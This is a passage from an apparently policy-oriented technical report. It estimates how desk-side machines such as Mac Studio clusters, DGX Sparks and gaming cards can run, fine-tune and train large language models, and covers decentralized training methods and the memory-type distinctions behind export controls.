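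Link limits restrict running a model much less. One person with one machine needs no link, and even when owners join machines to hold a larger model, each token can pass from one machine to the next as a few kilobytes of data. A company serving many users needs faster links. Zhao and colleagues calculate a best case for DeepSeek-V3 with one expert on each chip and about 32 tokens per chip at a time. For each layer, the chips send every token's data to nine experts and collect the results. Network links of 50GB per second would limit each user to 67 tokens a second. NVLink at 900GB per second would raise the limit to about 1,200, although they stress that nobody has tested this figure.

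By the same formula, links as slow as Thunderbolt 5 would allow about 13 tokens a second, still faster than most people read. Real systems would be slower, but the calculation suggests that a limit on link speed would mainly slow each user's answers. DeepSeek's own service supports this. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the company produced answers with groups of 144 H800s in 18 servers, connected by the same 50GB-per-second network links it used in training.

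Link speed can also help define a cluster. One proposed treaty counts chips as a single cluster if they communicate faster than 25Gb (about 3GB) per second. But any limit that relies on slow communication to prevent training becomes weaker as developers learn to train with less communication. Some methods let each group of chips train alone for hundreds of steps before it exchanges results with the others. If the ten sets behind 1GB-per-second links did this every 500 steps, with the same amount of data per exchange, communication would take up 24% of the time instead of 99%.

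## Joining Macs and workstations into small clusters

Running a trained model takes far less communication between machines than training one, so a few desk-side machines can share a model over ordinary cables. Owners do this mainly to hold models that are too large for one machine. Even at 4 bits, Muse Spark Open leaves too little of the largest Mac Studio's memory for intermediate results, according to Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026). It therefore needs more than one machine, and two of these Macs hold it easily.

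### Splitting a model by layers or within them

Pipeline and tensor parallelism, the methods for splitting a model in training, also work for running one. If two Macs share a 60-layer model in a pipeline, the first runs layers 1 to 30 and sends its result to the second, which runs the other 30 and picks the next token. The Macs combine their memory, but one user's answer gets no faster, because the first Mac needs that token before it can start on the next. With several users, both Macs can stay busy by working on different users' tokens.

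Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the machines, so they all work on the same token at once. Each machine reads only its share of the parameters. Since reading parameters limits decode speed, two machines could in theory decode almost twice as fast as one.

Splitting each layer across machines requires constant communication. A layer has two main steps. It first runs attention, which draws on earlier tokens, and then passes the result through a larger network, which in a mixture-of-experts model consists of the experts. After each step, every machine has only a partial result, and the machines have to add these together before any of them can continue. A 60-layer model therefore needs 120 exchanges per token, whereas a two-Mac pipeline needs one handover and a short message back.

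### Why delay matters more than link speed

These exchanges are small. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and passes 7,168 numbers per token from one layer to the next. At two bytes per number, each exchange is 14KB and 120 exchanges total 1.7MB, which Thunderbolt 5 can carry in 0.17 milliseconds.

But every message, however short, also has a fixed delay. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, puts it at 300 microseconds for Macs with ordinary networking and under 50 with RDMA (remote direct memory access), which moves data between machines without passing it through their operating systems. Users of a test version of macOS reported 5 to 9 microseconds, according to the forum member leman in *macOS 26.2 adds Infiniband over Thunderbolt support*. Hellas' *Bonus Round I* gives about 7 for two Linux machines with the same generation of Thunderbolt controller.

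The table shows how these delays would affect DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits on M3 Ultra Macs, which read their memory at 819GB per second. It assumes one delay per exchange and no other overhead.

| Setup | Delay per exchange | Delay per token | Reading time per token | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Mac | none | none | 22.6ms | 44 tokens/s |
| Four Macs, ordinary networking | 300μs | 36ms | 5.6ms | 24 tokens/s |
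| Four Macs, RDMA (Geerling) | 50μs | 6ms | 5.6ms | 85 tokens/s |
| Four Macs, RDMA (forum reports) | 9μs | 1.1ms | 5.6ms | 145 tokens/s |

With ordinary networking, four Macs would be slower than one. A cable with more bandwidth would hardly help, because almost all of the lost time comes from network latency.

*Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) found an even larger effect. Weinbach's four Macs ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 5 tokens a second over a standard connection and 25 with RDMA. The standard connection therefore added 160 milliseconds per token, or about 1.3 milliseconds per exchange. That is several times Geerling's 300 microseconds, probably because four machines need several messages in a row to complete one exchange.

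### RDMA over Thunderbolt 5

In December 2025, Apple added RDMA in macOS 26.2 for Macs with Thunderbolt 5. In ordinary networking, the sending machine's operating system copies data into packets, and the receiving machine's operating system unpacks them and copies the data again. With RDMA, a program reserves an area of memory for the Thunderbolt controller, which moves data directly between that area and the cable.

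Each Mac in the cluster keeps its own memory, so it is misleading for Apple to advertise "a vast shared memory pool" and for Geerling to write that the Macs act as if they had one giant pool. Apple's *TN3205*, a technical note for developers, states that a Mac can't write into another Mac's memory on its own. The receiving program must first specify where the data should go, and the message it expects must be the same size as the one sent. Each graphics processor still reads its part of the model from its own Mac's memory, at up to 1,200GB per second on an M5 Ultra, and only the small partial results cross the cable. Parameters fetched from another Mac would arrive more than a hundred times as slowly.

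The Macs also can't forward messages automatically. Connecting every pair directly takes *n* − 1 ports on each of *n* Macs and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 cables in total, or six cables for four Macs. Apple's note suggests a ring for five Macs, in which each Mac connects to two neighbors and the software forwards data meant for the others. A ring takes fewer cables but adds delay.

Setting up a cluster has become easier. To turn on RDMA, Geerling had to restart each Mac in recovery mode and type a command. By June 2026, a presenter in Apple's *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX* could turn it on in the settings menu, then start a model on four Mac Studios with one command from her laptop. MLX, Apple's free machine-learning library, uses tensor parallelism by default, and its communication software sends small messages over direct links and large ones around a ring.

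EXO, a free program from the startup EXO Labs, builds on MLX. It finds the machines on a network and determines how to divide a model among them. llama.cpp, a popular program that runs on many kinds of hardware, can also spread a model's layers over a network, but it didn't support RDMA when Geerling tested it.

### What the tests found

Geerling and Weinbach each tested a set of four M3 Ultra Mac Studios, two with 512GB of memory and two with 256GB, for a total of 1.5TB. Each set cost just under $40,000 at the time. Apple supplied the machines to both reviewers, who published on the same day. Geerling's speeds in the table come from AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost*, and the last row is Apple's own test.

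| Machines | Model | Bits | Software | One machine | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 Ultra | Qwen3 235B | not stated | EXO | 19.5 tokens/s | 26.2 | 31.9 |
| M3 Ultra | Qwen3 235B | not stated | llama.cpp | 20.4 | 17.2 | 15.2 |
| M3 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.1, 671 billion | about 4 | EXO | 21.1 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| M3 Ultra | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | 4 | EXO | too big | 21.6 | 28.3 |
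| M3 Ultra (Weinbach) | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | 4 | EXO | too big | – | about 25 |
| M5 Ultra (Apple) | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion | 4 | MLX | too big | – | over 36 |

(AppleInsider gives no bit width for DeepSeek V3.1, but at 8 bits it wouldn't fit on one machine.)

As expected from the methods they use, EXO gets faster with each added machine, while llama.cpp, which passes each token from one group of layers to the next, gets slower. Geerling attributes the slowdown to llama.cpp's inefficient way of spreading the layers across the machines.

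EXO's gains are well below the fourfold speedup that perfect division would give. With DeepSeek V3.1, four Macs were only 1.5 times as fast as one. The time per token fell from 47 milliseconds to 31, about what the Macs would save by dividing the reading. Roughly 25 of the remaining 31 milliseconds are delay and software overhead, which dividing the reading does not reduce.

Apple promises "up to" three times the speed with four machines, and in its June demonstration four M3 Ultras ran Qwen 3.6 at nearly three times the speed of one. But that model is dense, with 27 billion parameters, and takes 54GB at 16 bits. One Mac needs about 66 milliseconds to read it for each token, while four need about 16. Adding 6 milliseconds for exchanges between the machines would still leave a speedup of almost three times. With a mixture-of-experts model, the Macs read much less data per token, so the same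 delays take a larger share of the time. Most models that need a cluster are mixture-of-experts models, and the tests suggest a speedup nearer 1.5 times for them.

The programmer antirez bet in May 2026 that tensor parallelism wouldn't be viable at all over the links between two Macs or two DGX Sparks, and told readers to compare those links with NVLink. It did prove viable for decode in the Mac tests. The comparison with NVLink matters more for long prompts.

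### DGX Sparks and mixed clusters

Nvidia designed the DGX Spark for clustering. The company supports pairs with a combined 256GB of memory and, more recently, groups of up to four. Unlike Thunderbolt 5, the Spark's network port works with ordinary network switches, so owners don't have to run a cable between every two machines. Geerling also found that its plugs hold more securely than Thunderbolt 5's.

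A pair of Sparks still has slow memory. Llama 3.1 405B would fit at 4 bits, but the two machines could produce at most 2.7 tokens a second, even if they divided the model perfectly. Four Sparks have a combined bandwidth of 1,092GB per second, slightly less than that of a single M5 Ultra. In Geerling's test, one M3 Ultra Mac was faster and more efficient than two Dell computers that use the Spark's chip.

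The main benefit of pairing two Sparks is capacity. At 8 bits, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters fills nearly all of the pair's memory and wouldn't fit on one Spark. NVIDIA reports that a pair ran this model up to 2.6 times as fast in the company's 4-bit format as at 8 bits. Both tests used two Sparks, and the faster one also used speculative decoding, so the result doesn't show how much speed the second machine adds.

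Machines with AMD's Strix Halo chip can also form clusters. In *I clustered four Framework Mainboards to test huge LLMs*, Geerling reports that getting the tests to work took as long as running them. He later found that one M3 Ultra had more computing power than all four boards and used half the electricity.

A mixed cluster can assign each stage of inference to the machine that does it better. In a test by EXO Labs, a DGX Spark processed the prompt and an M3 Ultra Mac Studio wrote the answer. The Spark sent each layer's key-value cache to the Mac while calculating the next layer, so the transfer added almost no time. With Llama 3.1 8B, a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 32, the pair took 2.3 seconds, compared with 6.4 for the Mac alone and 4.3 for the Spark alone.

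The speedup would be smaller with a longer answer than the very short one used in this test. The Mac needed about 27 milliseconds to generate each token, so for a 1,000-token answer the pair would take 28 seconds and the Mac alone 32. The M5 Ultra also removes most of the reason to pair the machines, since it processes prompts up to four times as fast as the M3 Ultra, or about as fast as the Spark did here.

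Few people could have repeated the experiment at first. EXO still hadn't released the feature when the YouTuber Alex Ziskind tried it, so he had to use experimental code from other users, according to nixfred's *I Plugged a DGX Spark and Mac Together... and Didn't Expect This*. A simpler way to combine a Spark and a Mac is to split one model between them. Jaiswal did this in *Distributed LLM Inference Across NVIDIA Blackwell and Apple Silicon Over 10GbE* with a Spark and an older Mac Studio, which together had 248GB of memory.

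### Ports, crashes, prompts and users

The number of ports limits how far a Mac cluster can grow. The M5 Ultra version of the Mac Studio has six Thunderbolt 5 ports, enough in principle to connect seven Macs directly to one another with 21 cables. At the end of 2025, Geerling had seen no RDMA cluster of more than four Macs. He knew of no Thunderbolt 5 switch, and he doubted that the cabling would hold up for long in many places.

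He also had frequent crashes, some of them with unfinished software. When he ran a standard supercomputing test over Thunderbolt without RDMA, both Macs restarted after about a minute. Some tasks, such as system updates, required clicking through menus on every machine. Reliability seems to have improved soon afterward. By February 2026, UMFT, a medical university in Romania, had a stable cluster of four Mac Studios (UMFT's *EXO deployment on Mac Studio network with MLX RDMA over Thunderbolt 5* (2026)). The cluster used Ethernet to coordinate the machines and Thunderbolt to carry the model's data.

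Long prompts are a more basic problem. In prefill, the machines exchange results for thousands of tokens at once, so the amount of data matters again. With tensor parallelism, two Macs running DeepSeek-V3 send each other about 14GB for a prompt of 8,000 tokens. This takes about 2 seconds at the 50 to 60Gb per second that Geerling gives as Thunderbolt's real speed. Two M3 Ultras, each capable of about 26 trillion operations per second, would spend at least 11 seconds on the arithmetic, so the exchange adds little. Two M5 Ultras could finish the arithmetic in under 3 seconds, and the exchange would then take almost as long as the arithmetic.

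A pipeline avoids most of this traffic because each token's data crosses the cable only once. It can also speed up prefill, because the first Mac can start on the next part of the prompt while the second works on the previous part. Voorhees (2026) reports in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* that, in Apple's tests, splitting a model over several Macs made the first token appear up to 1.8 times sooner for very long prompts.

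Clusters are weakest at serving many people. Four M5 Ultras together read memory at 4,800GB per second, three-fifths of the rate of a single B300. Weinbach guessed that a server with Nvidia's B200 chips would have at least 50 times the throughput of his four Macs, at 50 times the power. Cloud company Vultr's *Kimi-K2.5 (1T) Validation Testing* reports about 1,777 tokens a second, including prompts, on an AMD-based server handling 50 requests at once with a later Kimi model of the same size. For that generation of models, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB300 NVL72 vs MI325X* gives 10,203 tokens a second per chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack, while each user gets 63 a second. The per-chip figure may also include prompts, but even a tenth of it would far exceed what four Macs can produce.

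### What it costs to hold the largest open model

The largest open-weight model appears to be Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company calls it the first open model in the 3-trillion class (Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The download is 1.56TB (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so it already uses only about 4.5 bits per parameter.

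Three 512GB Mac Studios have 1,536GB of memory, slightly too little for the model's weights. Four have 2,048GB, which leaves almost 490GB for caches and the operating systems. Four machines cost $89,196 at $22,299 each, and six of Apple's $70 cables add $420. Tom's Hardware reported that the wait for a Mac Studio in November was 13 to 15 weeks.

Eight 256GB Macs would hold just as much, cost about $2,800 less, and have twice the total memory bandwidth. But each Mac has too few ports to connect directly to all the others, and the resulting delays would probably cancel much of the gain.

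A server with eight B300s could hold the same model, but Nvidia publishes no price for one. A DGX Station, which has one slightly reduced B300, costs about $91,100, so half a million dollars is probably a low estimate for eight full chips with fast links. The power figures for the Macs use the 300 watts that Apple measured for an M5 Ultra running language models.

| | Four 512GB Macs | Eight 256GB Macs | Server with eight B300s |
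|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2,048GB | 2,048GB | 2,304GB |
| Total memory bandwidth | 4,800GB/s | 9,600GB/s | 64,000GB/s |
| Power | about 1,200W | about 2,400W | 11,200W for the chips alone |
| Price | $89,196 | $86,392 | probably $500,000 or more |

For someone who only needs to hold the model in memory, the Macs offer about five times as much memory per dollar as the server. Four of them can also run from one household outlet, whereas the server needs special wiring and cooling. Kimi K3's speed would depend mainly on how many parameters it uses per token. Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion, runs at 36 tokens a second on four M5 Ultras, and a model that uses more would be slower.

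Cost per token favors the server just as heavily. Four Macs running continuously for three years at 36 tokens per second would cost about $26 per million tokens for the hardware alone. SemiAnalysis puts the cost at $0.06 per million for the trillion-parameter Kimi models on Nvidia's rack. Batching would narrow this more than 400-fold gap but not close it.

Most other open models need less memory than Kimi K3. Before its release, the largest open model from a Chinese company had 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*. At 4.5 bits per parameter, a model that size takes up 900GB and fits on two 512GB Macs, which cost $44,598.

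Instead of buying a cluster, four colleagues who each have a Mac Studio for other work could connect them when they need a large model, which Weinbach thinks makes more sense. The machines don't have to match. An Apple engineer confirmed that a MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro chip should work with an M3 Ultra Mac Studio (Apple's *Different architecture M-chip connected over RDMA for inference*).

Mac clusters are hard to regulate at the point of sale. The M3 Ultra went on sale nine months before macOS 26.2, so its owners got RDMA through a free software update. RDMA also uses the same ports as their monitors and external drives. An export license or a limit on memory per machine would apply to each Mac separately, even if the buyer planned to connect four of them.

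## What desk-side machines can train

The four Macs that can run the largest open model can't train it. Training a model takes several times as much memory per parameter as running it, and far more arithmetic. Both amounts depend on what the owner wants to change in the model.

Training from scratch starts with random parameters and usually takes trillions of tokens. Full fine-tuning starts with a finished model and adjusts all its parameters on a much smaller set of examples, such as a company's support conversations. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added beside them. QLoRA does the same with a quantized model.

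### Memory per parameter

Running a 16-bit model takes two bytes of memory per parameter, but training it in the usual way takes 16: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter that can register very small changes, and eight for the optimizer, which uses the gradients to update the parameters. AdamW, the most common optimizer, uses those eight bytes to store two running averages, one of the parameter's recent gradients and one of their squares. Full fine-tuning needs as much memory as training from scratch because it updates the same number of parameters.

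LoRA avoids most of this. A matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million parameters. LoRA replaces it with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096. Together, *B* and *A* have 131,072 parameters, and only those need gradients and running averages.

The table shows the calculation for two Llama models, with LoRA matrices of this width beside every large matrix in every layer. The LoRA matrices add 42 million parameters to the smaller model and 207 million to the larger one.

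| Method | Bytes per parameter | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model at 16 bits | 2 | 16GB | 141GB |
| Full training, usual method | 16 | 128GB | 1,130GB |
| Full training, everything at 16 bits | 8 | 64GB | 565GB |
| LoRA | 2, plus 16 per added parameter | 17GB | 144GB |
| QLoRA | about 0.55, plus 16 per added parameter | 5GB | 42GB |

These totals exclude the intermediate results that the machine keeps for calculating gradients. These results can be large, but software can discard most of them and recalculate them later.

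A DGX Spark has about 120GB of usable memory, slightly too little to fully train the 8B model by the usual method. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used training library, still fully trained it on one Spark in under a day, so it must have stored some of the numbers at lower precision. A 512GB Mac Studio has enough memory to fully train a model with about 30 billion parameters by the usual method. For a 70B model, QLoRA fits easily on one Spark, but LoRA needs slightly more memory than one Spark has. NVIDIA's *Fine-tune with Pytorch* includes a version of LoRA that can split the model.

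Gaming cards can train models that need much more memory than the cards have. Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, trained a 7B model on a 16GB card by keeping most of the data (about 54GB) in the PC's system memory and fetching each layer when the card needed it. This works in training because the card processes thousands of tokens with each layer, which gives it time to fetch the next layer while it calculates.

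### How fast fine-tuning runs

The first three rows below are fine-tuning results NVIDIA published for the Spark. Signal65's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Case Study* (2026) tested LoRA on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. The other rows are Schultheis and Alistarh's measurements of full training with mostly 8-bit arithmetic.

| Machine | Model and method | Tokens per second |
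|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | Llama 3.2 3B, full | 13,520 |
| DGX Spark | Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6,970 |
| DGX Spark | Llama 3.3 70B, QLoRA | 760 |
| DGX Spark | Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, LoRA | 425 |
| DGX Spark | 7B, full | 2,400 |
| RTX 4090 | 7B, full | 4,300 |
| Four RTX 4090s | 32B, full | 3,400 |
| Four L40S cards | 32B, full | 4,200 |

NVIDIA's figures are implausibly high if taken literally. At six operations per parameter, 13,520 tokens a second on the 3B model would take about 260 trillion operations a second, twice the Spark's peak for 16-bit numbers. The company multiplies the number of examples by the maximum length of 2,048 tokens, so it is probably counting the padding that fills out shorter examples. The text above NVIDIA's table gives speeds six to eight times higher than the table does. In the forum thread *DGX Spark PyTorch LLM training throughput up to 8x slower than expected*,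 a user who followed NVIDIA's guide reports about 11,000 tokens a second on the 3B model and 9,000 on the 8B, which is close to the table's figures and far below those in the text.

Schultheis and Alistarh's result is more believable. By their count of 43 billion operations per token, the Spark sustained about 103 trillion operations a second. They also compared the RTX 4090, a gaming card, with the L40S, a data-center card that uses the same chip. Four RTX 4090s reached 81% of the speed of four L40S cards, even though the gaming cards have to exchange data through the PC's main memory instead of directly.

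Training speeds for Macs and the RTX Pro 6000 are harder to find than speeds for running models, but they can be estimated from each machine's peak arithmetic speed. That peak should be about 110 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the M5 Ultra and about 500 trillion for the RTX Pro 6000. If both reached 63% of their peak, as the Spark did in 16-bit training, the Mac would train a 7B model at about 1,600 tokens a second and the card at about 7,000.

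Fine-tuning is therefore practical on these machines. Ten million tokens, a generous set of examples for a narrow task, would take a Spark about 70 minutes with a 7B model. Such training can change a model a lot. Schultheis and Alistarh fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on grade-school math problems, and its score without worked examples in the prompt rose from 6% to about 36%. Qwen2.5 14B went from 14% to about 80%, but it had scored 84% before fine-tuning when given five examples in the prompt, so the training mostly drew out an ability it already had. The same methods can also remove a model's safeguards.

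### The arithmetic of training from scratch

For training from scratch, the machine's arithmetic speed sets the minimum time:

training time = 6 × active parameters × tokens ÷ operations per second

The next table assumes that a Spark sustains 125 trillion useful operations a second, slightly more than the 103 trillion that Schultheis and Alistarh measured. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any known training run.

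| Training run | Operations | Years on one DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, 200 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 0.5 |
| Puro-2B, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10²² | 4 |
| A run of 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ | 250 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 830 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 127,000 |

The last column also gives the number of Sparks needed to finish the run in one year if they lost no time to communication. Grok 4 would need 127,000 machines, which would cost about $500 million at the launch price and draw up to 30 megawatts. Epoch AI finds that the computation used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so current models have probably used several times as much as Grok 4.

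Memory is a further obstacle. By the usual method, training DeepSeek-V3 takes almost 11TB, so a single copy would fill about 90 Sparks.

Desk-side machines can train small models. Schultheis and Alistarh estimate that four RTX 4090s in one workstation would finish their example, the 1.5B run in the table, in about five weeks. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on RTX 5090s in 17.6 days. It came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model. The RTX 5090 is a consumer card, but they used 24 for the first phase and 96 for the second, far too many to keep at a desk. They put the computing cost at under $6,900 at rental-equivalent prices, but buying 96 cards at October's price of $8,500 each would cost over $800,000. The larger cluster also comes to about 41 H100-equivalents, well above the limit of 16 in one treaty proposal.

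### Training with rare communication

Owners of thousands of separate machines could in principle pool them over the internet, but not with the usual method of exchanging gradients at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years over typical home connections, which upload about 60Mb per second.

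DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, has the machines communicate much less often. Each participant starts with the same parameters and trains alone on its own text for *H* steps. It then calculates how far its parameters have moved. With *M* participants, the average movement is

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (parameters at the start − participant's parameters after *H* steps)

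The participants treat Δ as a gradient. A second optimizer applies it to the starting parameters, with momentum from earlier rounds, and they all continue from the result. According to Epoch AI, *H* can be as high as 500 with only a small loss in quality, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 500.

The loss in quality grows with the number of participants because their copies of the model drift apart. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times the computation to reach the same quality, and 127,000 Sparks would need about ten times. Nobody has tested this at anything near that scale.

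Later methods reduce the traffic further or remove the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into groups and exchanges one group at a time while training continues. SparseLoCo sends only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a reduction of about 146 times. Each participant saves most of what it left out and adds it to the next round.

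*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, no longer makes the participants wait for one another. A central program collects updates from whichever participants are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. This suits a mix of different, unreliable machines, although Google developed it for data centers. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, the chips spent 40% of their time on useful work when run as a single group and 86% when run as sixteen groups. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the method can also combine different generations of Google's AI chips in one training run.

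All these methods normally require each participant to hold the entire model and the data structures used to train it. A single Spark could take part only if the model had fewer than about 15 billion parameters, even with every value stored at 16 bits. For larger models, several machines have to share each copy.

### The largest runs over the internet

The next table lists the main public runs, with INTELLECT-1 from 2024 for comparison. The number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The figures for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), and those for Orion-100B come from *Orion-100B* (Cruz). The company Pluralis ran the other three and lists them in *What is Agora?*

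| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Hardware | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 112 H100s | calculating 82% of the time |
| Node0 (September 2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | over 1,700 consumer-grade cards | – |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | usually 8 B200s for each of up to 20 participants | calculating 94.5% of the time |
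| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | 8.6 billion | 532 billion | 2.7 × 10²² | 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer cards | 63% of data-center speed |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s | 65% of data-center speed |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | – | – |

Covenant-72B is the largest by training operations, using about a thousandth as many as Grok 4. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. Anyone could join, but each participant needed at least eight B200s, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent.

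Its efficiency figure may also be too high for ordinary connections. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of calculation, with each node limited to downloading 500Mb per second. At their compression rate, a participant must download about 37GB in total from 19 others, which would take ten minutes at that speed. The 70 seconds would make sense if each of the participant's eight chips had its own 500Mb-per-second link. With only one link per participant, the run would spend about a third of its time waiting.

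Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but it was only a two-day systems test and processed a thousandth as many tokens. Cruz calls it the largest run of its kind, though 0G, another company in the field, cites a June 2025 test of its own method with 107 billion parameters. Orion ran at 65% of a data center's speed during the training phases, but at about half when the pauses for synchronization are included.

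The Pluralis runs come closest to training on people's own machines. They split the model in a pipeline, so a gaming card needs to hold only a few layers. The difficulty is sending each machine's results to the next. Snewin calculates in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that one handover in Node0 would take about 5 seconds at 100Mb per second. Pluralis restricts the results to a small set of directions that all the machines know, so each machine sends only a short list of coordinates, which takes 0.05 seconds.

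Node0 ran on consumer hardware, with 303 participants over about three weeks. The run was small enough that one DGX Spark could do the same arithmetic in about five months.

The evidence that consumer hardware trained Pluralis-8B is mixed. *Agora* (2026) describes the run's 330 contributor nodes as mostly consumer graphics cards on internet connections. But a snapshot of the run's dashboard from Pluralis attributes 92% of the computing power to the company's own machines. The 61 machines connected at the time had an average peak of 466 trillion operations a second, almost three times that of an RTX 4090, so many of them were probably not gaming PCs. The whole 40-day run did about as much arithmetic as 20 well-used H100s would in the same time.

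Epoch AI found that the computation used in such runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, four times as fast as in frontier runs. It still thinks such runs are unlikely to catch up this decade, because organizers would have to recruit so many machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak, it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, one twenty-fifth of the total used to train Grok 4.

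### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than other kinds of training do. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in the better attempts. Developers use this method to teach already trained models to reason.

Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is ordinary decoding, limited by memory bandwidth, so it can take more chip time than training on them. The machines that generate attempts need only a recent copy of the model. They send back text and don't have to exchange gradients. A 32-billion-parameter model needs 64GB of memory to run at 16 bits, which fits in a 128GB laptop, but about 512GB to train by the usual method.

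The largest decentralized example Epoch AI found was INTELLECT-2, from 2025. Its developer, Prime Intellect, collected attempts from more than 800 nodes to train a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts supplied four times as much computation as the machines training the model, partly because the system discarded every group of attempts that all earned the same score, since those groups taught the model nothing.

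The remaining traffic is the updated model, which has to reach every worker. In an example from *AuroraRL* (2026), sending a 16GB model takes 1.3 seconds over a data-center network and 128 seconds at 1Gb per second. At the slower speed, workers that generate attempts for 45 seconds per round would spend most of their time waiting for the model.

One solution is to let them use a slightly old copy. INTELLECT-2 did this, and *ECHO-2* (2026) limits how old the copy may be and has workers pass new versions to one another. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out that some methods tolerate very little delay, and has the trainer send only LoRA updates. For an 8B model with the LoRA matrices described earlier, an update would be 84MB instead of 16GB, and would take 0.7 seconds to send at 1Gb per second. An organizer could then run the training on one server and leave the generating to desk-side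 machines on home connections.

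## Controls on high-bandwidth memory and machines that do not use it

Among the desk-side machines on sale in late 2026, only the DGX Station has HBM. The others use LPDDR or GDDR, while Nvidia's H100, H200 and B300 data-center chips use HBM. A regulator could therefore try to separate consumer from data-center hardware by memory type. The United States has restricted exports of HBM itself since December 2024.

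### How HBM, GDDR and LPDDR differ

All three are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. They differ mainly in how the memory connects to the processor.

To make HBM, a manufacturer thins eight to sixteen memory dies and stacks them on a base die that handles communication. Thousands of tiny vertical copper connections run through the stack. The company that assembles the chip then places several stacks beside the processor on a shared layer, usually a thin piece of silicon. The wires in this layer are much finer than those on a circuit board, so far more of them fit. They are also only a few millimeters long, which saves energy.

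A stack of HBM3e, the generation in the B300, has 1,024 data lines, while a GDDR7 chip has 32. Each HBM line is slower than a GDDR7 line and slightly slower than an LPDDR5X line, so HBM is faster overall only because it has more lines. The table counts 64 LPDDR5X lines as one package, which is a common width, though Apple may group them differently.

| | HBM3e | GDDR7 | LPDDR5X |
|---|---|---|---|
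| Example | B300 | RTX 5090 | Mac Studio, M5 Ultra |
| Data lines per package | 1,024 | 32 | 64 |
| Speed per line | about 8Gb/s | 28Gb/s | 9.6Gb/s |
| Bandwidth per package | 1,000GB/s | 112GB/s | 77GB/s |
| Memory per package | 36GB | 2GB | up to 32GB |
| Packages needed for a B300's bandwidth | 8 | about 71 | about 104 |

An LPDDR package holds almost as much data as an HBM stack but transfers it far more slowly. The B300, which uses HBM, can read its entire memory in 36 milliseconds, while a 512GB Mac Studio, which uses LPDDR, takes 427 milliseconds.

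HBM has usually cost several times as much per gigabyte as LPDDR because it takes more silicon and more manufacturing steps, and one bad die can ruin a whole stack. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. They also dominate GDDR and LPDDR, but LPDDR has a fourth large supplier, China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the company's share of the world DRAM market at 10% in the second quarter.

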